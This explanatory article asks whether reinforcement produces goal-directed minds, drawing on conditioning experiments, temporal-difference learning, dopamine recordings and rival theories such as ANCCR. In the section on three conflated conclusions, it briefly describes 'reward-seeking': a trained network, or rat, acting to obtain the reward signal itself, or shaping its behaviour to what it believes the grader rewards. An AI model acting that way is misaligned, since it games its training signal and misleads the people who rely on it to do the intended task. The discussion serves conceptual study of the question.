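# Does reinforcement create goal-directed minds? The evidence from dopamine, temporal-difference learning and animal behaviour

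## What does it mean to say that reinforcement creates a goal-directed mind?

Reinforcement changes a learner so that behaviour followed by reward becomes more likely. Psychologists have studied it in animals since the end of the nineteenth century. From about 1980, computer scientists built a family of learning algorithms on the same principle and named the field reinforcement learning. Neuroscientists connected the two lines of work in the 1990s, when they found that neurons releasing dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, fire in a pattern close to the error signal in one of these algorithms. Animals with such neurons also pursue goals. They look for food, remember where it is and try another route when the usual one is blocked. Some people conclude from this that a network trained by reward will come to pursue goals as well. Whether that follows depends largely on what "reward"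 and "goal-directed" mean.

### Conditioning

Experimenters can use two procedures to train a hungry rat in a small chamber with a lever, a loudspeaker and a food tray. In one, a tone sounds and a pellet drops into the tray a few seconds later, whatever the rat does. After enough pairings, the rat goes to the tray when it hears the tone. This is Pavlovian (or classical) conditioning, named after the physiologist Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs learned to salivate at the sound of a metronome that had preceded food. In the other procedure, the pellet drops only if the rat presses the lever, and the rat presses more and more often. Psychologists call this instrumental (or operant) conditioning, because the food depends on what the animal does. Most experiments contain some of each. For example, when a rat earns a pellet by pressing the lever, the click of the feeder still predicts the pellet.

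Thorndike (1911) set out the law of effect, the classic statement of instrumental learning, in *Animal Intelligence*. When an animal makes several responses in the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely when it recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection. Thorndike defined a satisfying state by the animal's behaviour rather than its private feelings, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or keep. He reasoned that a cat that can open a door by turning a button should learn fastest if the door opens after one second, and would almost certainly never learn if it opened after 500.

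### State, action, reward, value and policy

Reinforcement learning describes the same situation mathematically. The learner, or agent, is in some *state* (the lever is out, the rat stands beside it, its stomach is empty) and takes an *action*, such as pressing or grooming. At each step it receives a single number, the *reward*. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions.

Suppose that reward is 1 when the rat eats and 0 at every other moment. The rat presses, walks to the tray and eats. Only the last step earns anything, yet the press made it possible, and a learner that credited only the last step would never learn to press. *Value* deals with this. It is the total future reward that the agent can expect from a state or an action under its present policy, usually discounted for delay:

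G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward at the next step, R₂ is the reward at the step after that, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Value is the expected size of G. If γ is 0.9 and we count only one pellet, the value is 1 at the full tray, 0.9 at the lever with a pellet waiting, and 0.81 at the lever before the press. Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a short guide for philosophers, gives the example of grinding coffee beans, which is hardly rewarding but has value as a step towards drinking the coffee.

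An agent can arrive at good choices in two ways. *Model-free* learning adjusts values or actions directly from experienced reward, without using a model of what leads to what. After many pellets, the rat has in effect stored a high value for pressing. That value reflects past rewards but does not record whether they were pellets or sugar water. *Model-based* control uses a learned model of the world to work out the consequences of actions. For the rat, the model would include that pressing brings a pellet and that a pellet is worth having when hungry.

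The difference shows when circumstances change. Suppose the rat eats the pellets away from the lever and falls ill. A rat using a model can combine the facts that the lever produces pellets and that pellets made it ill, and stop pressing at once. A rat relying on its stored number should keep pressing until fresh experience at the lever lowers that number. In outcome devaluation, the standard test for telling the two apart, experimenters make the outcome unwanted after training, then observe whether the animal still performs the action when the outcome is not delivered.

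Psychologists have their own pair of terms, which they often map onto this one. A *goal-directed action* depends on knowledge of its outcome and on that outcome's current value. A *habit* is a response that a situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. According to *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026), the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour is that goals combine with new knowledge. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps will start to stretch without first being rewarded for it.

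Good performance on a familiar task is weak evidence of any of this. The forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* takes an example from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, in which two programs play noughts and crosses identically, although one searches possible continuations and the other looks up each position in a table. A commenter on the post objected to reserving "goal-directed" for agents with models, because strong model-free game players also look goal-directed, and preferred a spectrum. That is a fair point about ordinary usage, but the psychologists' definition has the advantage that experimenters can test it.

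### The signal and the thing wanted

In everyday talk, "reward" can mean the pellet a rat gets, the signal the pellet sets off in its brain, or whatever the rat is after. These three can differ. The pellet is an *outcome*, an event in the world that an action brings about. Strictly, reward is the signal that drives learning. The rat's *goal* is what it wants, and knowing the outcome and the reward signal isn't enough to tell us what that is.

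The difference between being trained by reward and pursuing it is easiest to see in an artificial network. During training, the reward helps to set the size and direction of changes to the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. The network need not receive the reward as an input, so it could learn to press a simulated lever without representing reward. It could also learn to predict the reward signal and choose actions because they raise it. An observer who knows only that reward trained the network cannot tell which of these it learned.

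Researchers routinely describe the agent's goal as maximising reward. This describes the problem they have set, since they choose a reward and keep the algorithms that collect a lot of it. It may not describe what a trained network represents, and the wording makes this difference easy to miss.

A programmer specifies the reward for a machine, but no one does this for an animal. Haas cites the psychologists Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield, who call this the paradox of reward because the taste of food is just another sensory observation, and the animal itself has to assign it value. Evolution may have supplied mechanisms that convert certain sensations into reward signals. Juechems and Summerfield add that people may also set themselves targets, such as getting married, and generate reward based on how close they are to reaching them. If so, some goals come before the reward signal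 and help produce it, the reverse of the order assumed in the argument from dopamine.

### The inference in four steps

Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. Brains learn by means of a dopamine signal that reports errors in the prediction of reward.
2. That learning produced the goal-directedness of animals.
3. Reinforcement learning trains artificial networks with a similar signal.
4. So those networks will become goal-directed too.

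Recordings from dopamine neurons bear on premise 1, as do experiments that test the error account against rival accounts of what dopamine does. Haas points out that reinforcement learning can be useful for thinking about the mind without supposing that the brain literally runs its algorithms. The inference does require that supposition, because it relies on a shared mechanism.

Premise 2 is much harder to establish, because animals could have both dopamine neurons and goals without one having produced the other. The relevant evidence comes from devaluation experiments, studies of how longer training changes an action, and rats that learn the layout of a maze before any food appears in it. Another question is what the reward signal trains. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes imagines a camper, Ned, who has a nasty encounter with a spider. It makes sense for this to put Ned off camping in the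 outback, but if the same signal trained his visual system, it would also make him less likely to recognise the next spider. Byrnes concludes that much of the brain's processing must learn from something other than the main reward signal. Knowledge of consequences, which goal-directed action requires, may well be learned that way too.

For premise 3, the issue is how much similarity is enough. A brain and a network may both learn from prediction errors but differ in where the reward comes from, which parts the error changes, and what they had already learned. A language model, for instance, has learned from a vast body of text before reinforcement begins.

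Researchers can also test the conclusion directly by examining whether trained networks plan, what they pursue in unfamiliar situations, and how they perform on the tests psychologists give to animals. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) reports that an agent built on a language model can show goal-directed learning, but adds that devaluation tasks are simple and that simple tasks have many solutions. Passing such a task is therefore better evidence of how the agent behaves than of how it produces that behaviour. Networks might become goal-directed for reasons unrelated to dopamine, so the conclusion could be true even if the premises were false. The argument is also an analogy, so the truth of all three premises would not guarantee the conclusion.

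### "Reward is enough"

The boldest case for the power of reward, *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), makes little use of dopamine. It proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise the reward of an agent acting in its environment. To keep its hunger down, a squirrel has to recognise nuts, handle them, decide where to hide them, remember the hiding places and mislead potential thieves. An agent with an odder reward, such as one point for each round pebble it collects, might need to understand tides, use tools, persuade people to help and eventually found a company. On this view, the abilities arise from the richness of the environment, and the choice of reward matters surprisingly little.

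Silver and colleagues also conjecture that a powerful agent learning by trial and error to maximise reward in a rich environment would in practice develop general intelligence. Their main example is AlphaZero, which discovered new openings and styles of play in Go. The program received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. They offer no guarantee of how much experience such learning takes, and they acknowledge that it fails in some artificial environments.

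The claim that a reward-maximising squirrel must plan is about the problem the squirrel faces. Showing that reinforcement will turn a particular learner into a planner requires different evidence, about the learner itself, and the hypothesis is deliberately neutral on how the agent works inside. AlphaZero does not provide that evidence, because its designers gave it a procedure for searching ahead. Maximising reward also requires foresight only where nothing simpler works. If the rat in the chamber only has to press the lever when it comes out, a simple trigger is enough to collect every pellet.

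"Reward is enough" builds on an older idea, the *reward hypothesis* of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a co-author of the 2021 paper. Sutton proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. His hypothesis is about what rewards can express, whereas "Reward is enough" is about the abilities that arise in pursuit of any one reward.

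If any fixed way of behaving counts as a goal, then any reflex has a goal and the reward hypothesis is trivially true. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) note in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, a designer can give a reward of +1 for every action that matches the behaviour and −1 for every other action.

Read as a claim about preferences, the reward hypothesis holds only under conditions that *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling and colleagues, 2022) identifies. A reward function that depends only on the present step can capture a set of preferences exactly when those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from classical expected utility theory: any two prospects are comparable, preferences are not circular, small changes in probability do not cause abrupt changes in preference, and mixing two prospects with the same third one does not reverse their order. The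 fifth, roughly, ties the weight of later outcomes to the discount factor.

Some clear aims cannot be captured by a reward that depends only on the current room and lever press. Suppose the rat alternates between two rooms, each with a left and a right lever, and the aim is for it to always use the same side, no matter which. If the reward is higher for the left lever in the second room, it is higher whichever lever the rat pressed in the first, so it cannot make both "always left" and "always right" better than mixing the two. A reward that also depended on the previous press could do this.

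In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) object that researchers tend to assume the reward hypothesis without checking whether its axioms suit the goal in question. The first axiom rules out values that cannot be compared on one scale, as may be the case with happiness and justice. The axiom about mixtures excludes some attitudes to risk. Many people prefer a sure prize to a gamble on a larger one, but prefer the larger prize when both are unlikely, and no expected sum of rewards reproduces that pattern. Abel and colleagues want the field to recognise what reward leaves out and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, but not to give up reward.

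A second complaint in the same paper probably matters more for the argument from dopamine. Abel and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model of the environment but none of the agent. Such a theory can define precisely what a learner should achieve, but it provides almost no description of what the learner will be like once it succeeds. Psychologists use "goal-directed" to describe what the learner is like.

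### Nothing but triggered responses

Others have expected reinforcement to produce no goals at all. Thorndike denied that the idea of a result can in itself produce an act. He argued that all learning is explained by the law of effect and a law of exercise, under which repetition strengthens a connection. On this account, the sight of the lever triggers the press. The pellet only strengthened that connection in the past, so the rat's behaviour only looks purposeful. Simple rules can give that impression. One participant in the discussion of *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* mentions an agent that gets through a maze by keeping its right hand on the wall. The agent has no map, but the rule works in any maze whose walls all connect.

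Thorndike's conclusion assumes that reinforcement can only strengthen links between situations and responses, in which case it can produce only triggered responses. Silver and colleagues distinguish their position from behaviourism, the school that grew out of work like Thorndike's, on the ground that a reinforcement learning agent may construct and use internal states. In a network with memory, reward might strengthen an internal process that predicts consequences, provided that the network can form such a process and that the process helps to obtain reward. Reinforcement alone therefore does not imply either a mind with goals or a set of reflexes.

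### Three conclusions that people run together

"Reinforcement creates goal-directed minds" can stand for any of these claims:

- **Reward shapes behaviour.** The rat presses more because pellets followed pressing. Thorndike and Silver would agree on this much, and it says nothing about what goes on in the rat.
- **Reward builds a capacity for goal-directed action.** Through reinforcement the rat comes to know what pressing brings, and it presses or refrains according to what a pellet is worth to it now.
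- **Reward becomes the goal.** The rat acts in order to obtain the reward signal itself. Such a rat would leave the lever for any easier way of setting off the signal, including one that never produced food. The counterpart in an artificial network is reward-seeking, in which the network's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next. If a rat stops pressing a lever after the pellets have made it ill, this shows that it can act on expected consequences, but not that reinforcement gave it that ability. The rat's goal may also have been the pellets all along.

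## How does temporal-difference learning work, and how closely do dopamine neurons follow it?

The argument from dopamine starts from a resemblance between the firing of dopamine neurons and one quantity in temporal-difference (TD) learning, an algorithm for learning how much reward to expect. A learner could wait until the end of each trial, add up the reward and then correct all its predictions, but it would have to remember them until then. TD learning corrects each prediction sooner, by comparing it with the next one.

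### The error and the update

When the learner moves from one state to the next, it computes the TD error, written δ:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward that arrives with the move, V(now) is the value the learner had given to the state it is leaving, V(next) is the value of the state it enters, and γ is the discount factor. The reward still to come from any state is whatever arrives at this step plus whatever comes after it. If the values are right, then, V(now) equals r + γV(next) on average, and the errors average zero. A positive error means that things have turned out better than predicted, and a negative error means worse. The learner corrects the old value by a fraction of the error, and that fraction, α, is the learning rate:

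V(now) ← V(now) + αδ

Suppose a monkey sees a light (the cue) and, after a short delay, gets a drop of juice, which counts as a reward of 1 and ends the trial. The discount factor γ is 1, the learning rate α is 0.5, and all values start at 0.

In trial 1, the move from cue to delay brings no reward and both values are 0, so nothing changes. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the delay's value rises to 0.5.

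In trial 2, the move from cue to delay produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the cue gains 0.25. No juice has arrived yet, so the cue gains value only because it leads to a state that already has some. When the juice comes, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the delay's value rises to 0.75.

From trial 3 there is also an error when the light comes on. Because the light appears at unpredictable times, the value of the moment before it stays at 0, and the error is the jump from 0 to the light's value.

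| Trial | Error when the cue appears | Error from cue to delay | Error when the juice arrives | Cue's value after the trial | Delay's value after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 11 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

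The three errors in each trial add up to 1, apart from rounding. Learning moves the surprise from the juice to the earliest event that predicts the juice.

If the juice is left out in trial 12, the error at the end of the delay is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, and the delay's value drops to 0.5. In trial 13 the cue leads to a delay with a value of only 0.5, so the cue's value also falls, to about 0.75.

### Where the algorithm came from

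*A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the idea to an effect that the psychologist Leon Kamin found in rats in the 1960s. If a light already signals food reliably, and a sound is then added to the light before the same food, rats learn little or nothing about the sound. Kamin called this blocking. It was a problem for the view that animals learn whenever two events occur close together, because the sound and the food did occur close together.

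In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed an equation for how animals learn to predict reward from cues. On each trial, each cue's prediction changes in proportion to the difference between the reward received and the reward predicted by all the cues present together. If a light already predicts a reward of 1 and the food is worth 1, the difference is 0, so a sound played with the light gains no predictive value.

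Their rule treats a whole trial as a single event, so it cannot describe when during the trial an animal expects food. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the rule to successive moments, and Sutton set out the general method in 1988. The extended rule also explained second-order conditioning, in which a new cue comes to produce a response after being paired with a trained cue, even though no food follows the new one. The cue in the worked example gained its first 0.25 in the same way. Programmers soon applied the method outside psychology, using it to train a program that played backgammon at master level.

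### Recordings from monkeys

Most of the dopamine neurons in these studies lie in two neighbouring parts of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Their fibres extend to many brain areas, especially the striatum, a large structure below the cortex that helps select actions. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared recordings from single neurons in alert monkeys with the prediction errors of a TD model.

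In one task, a monkey received fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice, which is when the error occurs in trial 1 of the table. After several days of training, they fired the burst at the light and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing fell below its resting rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the light, although no event in between marked the time. If the resting rate stands for an error of zero, the neurons match the worked example at the start of training, at the end, and in the trial where the reward is omitted.

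Some limits to the resemblance were visible from the start. Only 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons showed these responses. New stimuli that made the monkey turn and look also triggered bursts the first few times they appeared, although no reward had followed them.

The model also depends on an assumption about time. The worked example has a single delay state, but Schultz and colleagues gave their model a separate adjustable weight for every time step after the cue so that it could predict juice at a specific moment. They acknowledged that virtually nothing was known about how the brain does this.

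The neurons' response to changes in timing also differed from the simple model. When experimenters delivered the juice half a second early or late, the neurons fired at it again, as the model predicts, but their firing dipped at the usual time only when the juice was late. The simple model predicts a dip after early juice too, because early juice doesn't cancel the prediction for the usual time. *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors* (Starkweather and Uchida, 2021) describes a fix in which values depend on what the animal believes about its situation, not just on the time since the cue. An animal that has had its juice can then infer that the trial is over. The equation stays the same, but the states now include some knowledge of how the task works.

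The evidence is weaker for the middle rows of the table than for the first and last. According to *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, small error signals move backwards from reward to cue, as the algorithm requires, but only in some learning tasks. An animal could in principle get from the first row to the last without this backward movement.

The shift from reward to cue has been seen in humans as well as monkeys. Sands, Batten and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning*, measured dopamine in the noses of healthy people during one task with a liquid reward and another with money. In both, the dopamine peak moved from the reward to the cue during training. In the money task, the pattern readjusted quickly when the experimenters changed the size or timing of the reward without warning.

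### Making an error by hand

A signal could match the TD error perfectly and still be a by-product of learning that happens elsewhere. To test whether the signal causes learning, researchers have to change it, which they can do with optogenetics. A virus carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein into chosen neurons, and light from an implanted optical fibre switches those neurons on or off within milliseconds.

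Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, used the method to study Kamin's blocking effect. Over 14 or 15 sessions, rats learned that a sound meant they could get sugar solution by going to a port in the wall. For the next four days a flashing light accompanied the sound, and the sugar stayed the same. Since the sound already predicted the sugar, the prediction error should have been zero and the rats should have learned little about the light.

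Nine of the rats also received a one-second burst of dopamine stimulation each time the sugar arrived. If dopamine acts as δ, the burst turns an error of zero into a positive one. Another nine received the same stimulation between trials, and ten littermates received the laser light but lacked the light-sensitive protein. A day later, all of them saw the flashing light alone, without sugar or stimulation. The first time the light appeared, the rats that had received stimulation with the sugar spent more time in the port than either comparison group. Averaged over all three presentations, the difference between groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Perhaps the rats had already begun to learn from the missing sugar that the light was worthless.

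Steinberg and colleagues then tried to cancel a negative error. After rats had learned that a sound signalled sugar, the experimenters gave them water or nothing instead, and stimulated their dopamine neurons when the sugar would have come. These rats kept going to the port more than the comparison rats did, and some of the difference remained the next day, without stimulation. The stimulation did not keep their responding at its old level, so either it failed to cancel the whole dip in dopamine or other circuits also help animals to stop responding.

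Inhibiting dopamine neurons has the opposite effect. In one experiment that Starkweather and Uchida review, rats first learned that each of two cues predicted three food pellets. The experimenters then presented the cues together and gave six pellets, the number the cues jointly predicted. When they silenced dopamine neurons while the rats ate the last three, one of the cues came to influence the rats' behaviour less, as if they had received fewer pellets than predicted. In another experiment, mice chose between two levers, and silencing dopamine neurons at the time of the outcome made the mice less likely to choose the lever they had just pressed.

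### Surprise or worth?

Stimulation at the moment of reward might instead make the sugar more rewarding. The rats would then learn about the flashing light because the sugar was better than expected, even if dopamine carried no error signal.

Steinberg and colleagues tested this with two flavours of sugar solution that rats liked equally. Over eight training sessions, they paired dopamine stimulation with drinking one flavour but not the other. When later given a choice, the rats still drank both equally. If the stimulation had made the sugar more valuable to the rats, they should have come to prefer the flavour paired with it.

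A later experiment directly addressed the same alternative. *Dopamine and learning* (Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes, 2025), a *Current Biology* commentary on the experiment, concludes that dopamine drives learning by generating a prediction error, and not simply by changing how much the reward seems to be worth. This leaves open whether dopamine sometimes does both.

Researchers often describe the burst at the cue as the cue's value, and recordings alone cannot show that it is a prediction error instead. The worked example shows why, since in every row of the table the error when the cue appears equals the cue's value after the previous trial. To separate the two, an experimenter has to remove the burst and see what else is lost.

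In 2020, Maes and colleagues tested whether the dopamine burst at a cue is the prediction of reward itself or a prediction error. They trained 16 rats to expect food after a visual cue, then presented that cue together with a new sound before the same food, and silenced dopamine neurons for 2.5 seconds around the start of the visual cue. If the burst were the prediction, removing it would make the food surprising again, and the rats would learn about the sound. If the burst were an error, the prediction would survive, because it comes from the cue's stored value, and would still prevent learning about the sound, an effect called blocking. The rats showed normal blocking, responding no more to this sound than to one that had accompanied the visual cue without the silencing.

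Finding no difference in the first half of the experiment would prove little if the laser had no effect, so the second half tested whether it did. The same rats heard other new sounds followed by the visual cue but no food, so only the TD error at the visual cue could give a sound any value. Silencing the neurons when the cue appeared prevented the rats from learning about the sound, but silencing them between trials did not.

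Starkweather and Uchida find the design compelling but raise two doubts. A value signal could have recovered after the brief silencing ended, in time to block learning about the sound. The experimenters also did not record from the dopamine neurons, so nobody knows exactly what the laser did to them.

*Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* reports that, in mice making choices, dopamine activity reflected predicted value before the outcome and prediction error after it, and that learning depended only on the prediction error. This fits the TD account fairly well, because a burst at the start of a trial could teach an animal about what came before the burst, but not whether its upcoming choice will be rewarded.

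### Where the brain does the subtraction

These experiments don't show how the brain computes V(next) − V(now). Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, looked for the computation in the connections between dopamine neurons and the striatum. Food and water engage learning all over the brain, so the researchers used no natural reward. Mice smelled an odour, and on 75 per cent of trials the researchers then stimulated dopamine fibres in part of the nucleus accumbens, a region of the striatum. They matched the stimulation to the dopamine response that a drop of water produces. A second odour was never followed by stimulation.

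Over days of training, the five mice with light-sensitive fibres developed all three signs of a TD error, and three control mice did not. Dopamine rose at the first odour, rose less to stimulation that the odour predicted than to unpredicted stimulation, and dipped when expected stimulation did not come. The rise at the odour and the dip were about 5 per cent of the size of the response to unexpected water. Campbell and colleagues suggest that their stimulation was too local and weak to produce larger effects, or that natural reward supplies something else that learning needs.

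The training also changed neurons in the striatum that carry the D1 type of dopamine receptor. They became more active after the first odour and stayed more active through the trial, but did not respond directly to the dopamine stimulation. This is how V, rather than δ, should behave. Neighbouring neurons with the D2 receptor did not change in this way.

The experimenters then stimulated D1 neurons in untrained mice with seven patterns of light pulses and recorded dopamine. Dopamine neurons fired a burst when the D1 neurons switched on, and their firing dipped when the D1 neurons switched off. If V stays at 1 and no reward comes, the TD error is γ − 1, which is zero if γ is 1 and slightly negative if γ is less. Under steady stimulation, dopamine settled below its resting level, and it sank further when the stimulation was stronger. The circuit therefore computes something closer to a TD error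 with discounting than to a plain rate of change.

Campbell and colleagues used these responses to estimate γ at 0.53 per second, which would make a reward one second away worth about half as much as an immediate one. One earlier estimate from mice doing a task was 0.56, but another was about 0.9, so the close agreement with the first may be partly luck.

Since D1 neurons inhibit the cells they contact, the initial burst was unexpected. Presumably they act partly through a chain, by inhibiting other neurons that normally inhibit dopamine neurons, while a slower inhibitory route produces the dip. The experimenters have not identified the chain, but they showed that the same region affects dopamine responses to natural reward. After mice had learned that an odour predicted water, injecting a drug that silences the region reduced the dopamine response to the odour and greatly increased the response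 to the predicted water. The response to water that came without warning did not change. This fits the equation with V removed, since the predicted water is then treated as unexpected.

In *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026), Kauê Costa, a co-author of the historical review, said the experiment would be stronger if it had shown that the stimulation changes what mice choose. The mice made more anticipatory facial movements after the first odour, but they had no choice to make, and the neural changes appeared even in mice whose movements had not changed. Costa also pointed out that the mice were awake, so other brain regions could have contributed.

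Other work does connect dopamine stimulation with choice. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes an experiment in which monkeys received juice after each of two pictures, with dopamine stimulation added for only one of them. Within 20 to 25 repetitions, the monkeys came to prefer that picture. Nobody has shown that the small circuit of D1 and dopamine neurons is enough to produce such a preference. The new evidence also does not settle the argument between prediction error and rival theories of dopamine, at least one of which also involves comparing successive values.

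### From predictions to actions

The learner in the worked example only predicts the juice and does nothing to get it. Schultz and colleagues proposed that the same error could also train actions. A rat that takes a wrong turn in a maze may not reach the dead end until many steps later, and then has to work out which turn was wrong. But if each position already has a learned value, the wrong turn produces a negative error immediately, because it leads to a position with a lower value. The rat can improve its policy by repeating actions that are followed by positive errors and dropping the rest.

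Even very simple models can use prediction errors to choose actions. One model kept moving in the same direction while the error was positive and otherwise picked a new direction at random. It reproduced how bees forage on flowers with varying amounts of nectar. Schultz and colleagues also simulated a creature with three adjustable weights, one for each colour of block in its arena. After training, the weights reflected how much reward each colour held, and the creature could use the errors to turn towards the richest block. The researchers called these weights a kind of cognitive map, but the weights represented only the amount of reward, not the kind.

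The monkeys' neurons have the same limitation, since they responded alike to a morsel of apple and a drop of juice. Schultz and colleagues warned that a learner with only this signal might learn to approach food when it is thirsty, and they inferred that other parts of the brain must keep track of what each reward is. The equation also takes the reward, r, as given. Nathaniel Daw, a computational neuroscientist at Princeton, told Mesa that it is still unclear how the brain determines a reward's value.

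The experiments are good evidence that dopamine can drive the learning of reward predictions. These predictions are cached values, which change only through further experience, so a rat relying on them would keep pressing for pellets that had made it ill. The temporal-difference equation has no term for a goal or for the identity of the outcome.

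## Is reward prediction error the right account of dopamine?

Most of the evidence for the temporal-difference (TD) account came from well-trained animals facing one or two cues. Neuroscientists have since recorded dopamine in animals that are still learning or performing more complex tasks, and the signal often looks different. Some researchers want to extend the TD account, while others want to replace it. The choice matters because the rival theories differ on what dopamine teaches an animal.

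### Responses to more than reward

In 2019, Ben Engelhard, Ilana Witten, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published recordings from dopamine neurons in mice navigating a virtual maze. Daw had assumed that prediction errors would explain the data, but they did not, according to *Reconstructing dopamine's link to reward*, a survey of the debate by the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. Some neurons responded to visual cues, others to movement or to the mental demands of the task.

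Other laboratories have found dopamine signals with no obvious link to reward. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine responds to threats and helps mice learn to avoid them, while other signals there reflect errors in predicting the animal's own actions. Dopamine also fluctuates when mice move spontaneously, and even when they sit still. Kutlu, Zachry and colleagues (2022) found in *Dopamine signaling in the nucleus accumbens core mediates latent inhibition* that new neutral cues triggered dopamine release in mice, and that the response faded to baseline with repetition. A cue that has never predicted anything has no learned value, so the simple TD equation does not predict a response.

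Daw, Witten and colleagues proposed a fix for the theory in 2024. No dopamine neuron receives input from the whole brain, so in their model each neuron computes its error from only some features of the situation. Suppose a mouse's prediction of reward is the sum of two parts, one based on where it is and the other on what it sees. A neuron that receives only the visual part will fire when a picture that predicts reward appears on the wall, but not when the mouse takes a step towards the exit. The neurons' signals still add up to the full prediction error. Joshua Dudman, who favours a different theory, told The Transmitter that the model matches the data only qualitatively.

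### Dopamine that climbs towards the reward

As an animal approaches a reward, its dopamine sometimes rises steadily instead of in a burst. Researchers first reported this pattern, called a ramp, in 2013. *Dynamic mesolimbic dopamine signaling during action sequence learning and expectation violation* (Collins, Greenfield and colleagues, 2016) reported ramps in rats performing a sequence of lever presses for food.

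A ramp that persists after training is a problem for simple TD learning. If a positive error occurs late in the approach, the learner raises the value of the moment just before it. On the next trial the learner expects more at that moment, so the late error is smaller. After enough trials, the errors along the way should vanish. This mostly happened in Collins's rats. Dopamine began to rise earlier and earlier in the sequence, until only a brief response to the first, unexpected sign of reward remained. In other experiments, however, ramps have persisted.

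Dopamine ramps may reflect value itself, which is highest near the reward. The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?* describes an experiment that tested this by suddenly moving mice forwards or backwards in a virtual corridor. If dopamine tracked value, it should have shifted to a new level and stayed there. Instead, it rose briefly after a forward move and dipped briefly after a backward one, as it would if it signalled changes in value.

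TD theorists therefore have to explain why the errors persist. One proposal is that learned values fade a little between trials, so the animal has to relearn what was lost on each trial. Others involve the animal's uncertainty about where it is. Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond* that a suitably generalised prediction error can explain ramps, responses to sensation and movement, and dopamine's influence on the choice of action. They add that several other findings seem to need fundamentally different explanations.

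### Looking back from the reward

The main rival theory reverses the direction of TD learning, in which the learner predicts what will follow a cue. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) propose in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* that animals wait until something important happens and then look back for its cause. In The Transmitter's *Dopamine and the need for alternative theories*, Vijay Namboodiri, whose laboratory developed the theory, compares this to feeling sick after a meal at a new restaurant, thinking back to the likely cause and avoiding the place from then on.

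The theory is called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), short for adjusted net contingency for causal relations. It works like this:

1. The animal keeps a fading memory of recent events.
2. When a meaningful event such as food occurs, the animal checks which cues are still in that memory. Over many rewards, this gives p(cue | reward), the proportion of rewards that the cue preceded.
3. It compares this proportion with how often the cue would be in memory by chance.
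4. It turns the result into a forecast by Bayes' rule: p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue).
5. Once the animal has learned that a cue causes reward, the cue becomes meaningful too, and the animal starts to look for the causes of the cue.

Dopamine, on this theory, signals that the present event is meaningful enough to look back from.

Suppose a rat hears 40 tones in an afternoon and gets 10 pellets, 8 of them shortly after a tone. Then p(tone | pellet) is 0.8. If a tone is in recent memory at only 10 per cent of randomly chosen moments, tones precede pellets far more often than expected by chance. There are a quarter as many pellets as tones, so the forecast probability that a pellet will follow a tone is 0.8 × 10/40 = 0.2. Counting forwards gives the same answer, since 8 of the 40 tones were followed by a pellet.

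The two methods differ in when the rat learns. A rat that looks forward revises its estimate after every tone, while one that looks back revises the 0.8 only when a pellet arrives. If the pellets stop, the forecast falls to zero under both methods, but the rat that looks back keeps the 0.8 because no pellet arrives to change it, so it still remembers that pellets usually followed a tone.

### Eleven tests

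In simulations, ANCCR reproduces many of the classic results, including Kamin's blocking effect and the learning that Steinberg and colleagues restored by stimulating dopamine neurons. Those results therefore cannot decide between the theories. Jeong and colleagues designed eleven tests on which ANCCR and standard TD models disagree, and measured dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens, where support for the TD account was strongest. ANCCR made the better prediction every time. Five of the tests give the flavour:

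| What the experimenters did | What standard TD models predict | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gave untrained mice drops of sugar solution at random, every 12 seconds on average | The response to sugar shrinks slightly as the setting comes to predict it | The response grew in all eight mice |
| Lengthened the delay between a tone and sugar from 3 to 9 seconds | A smaller response to the tone, and a dip when sugar fails to come at 3 seconds | No significant change, and no dip |
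| Stopped giving sugar after the tone | The response to the tone disappears along with anticipatory licking | The response outlasted the licking |
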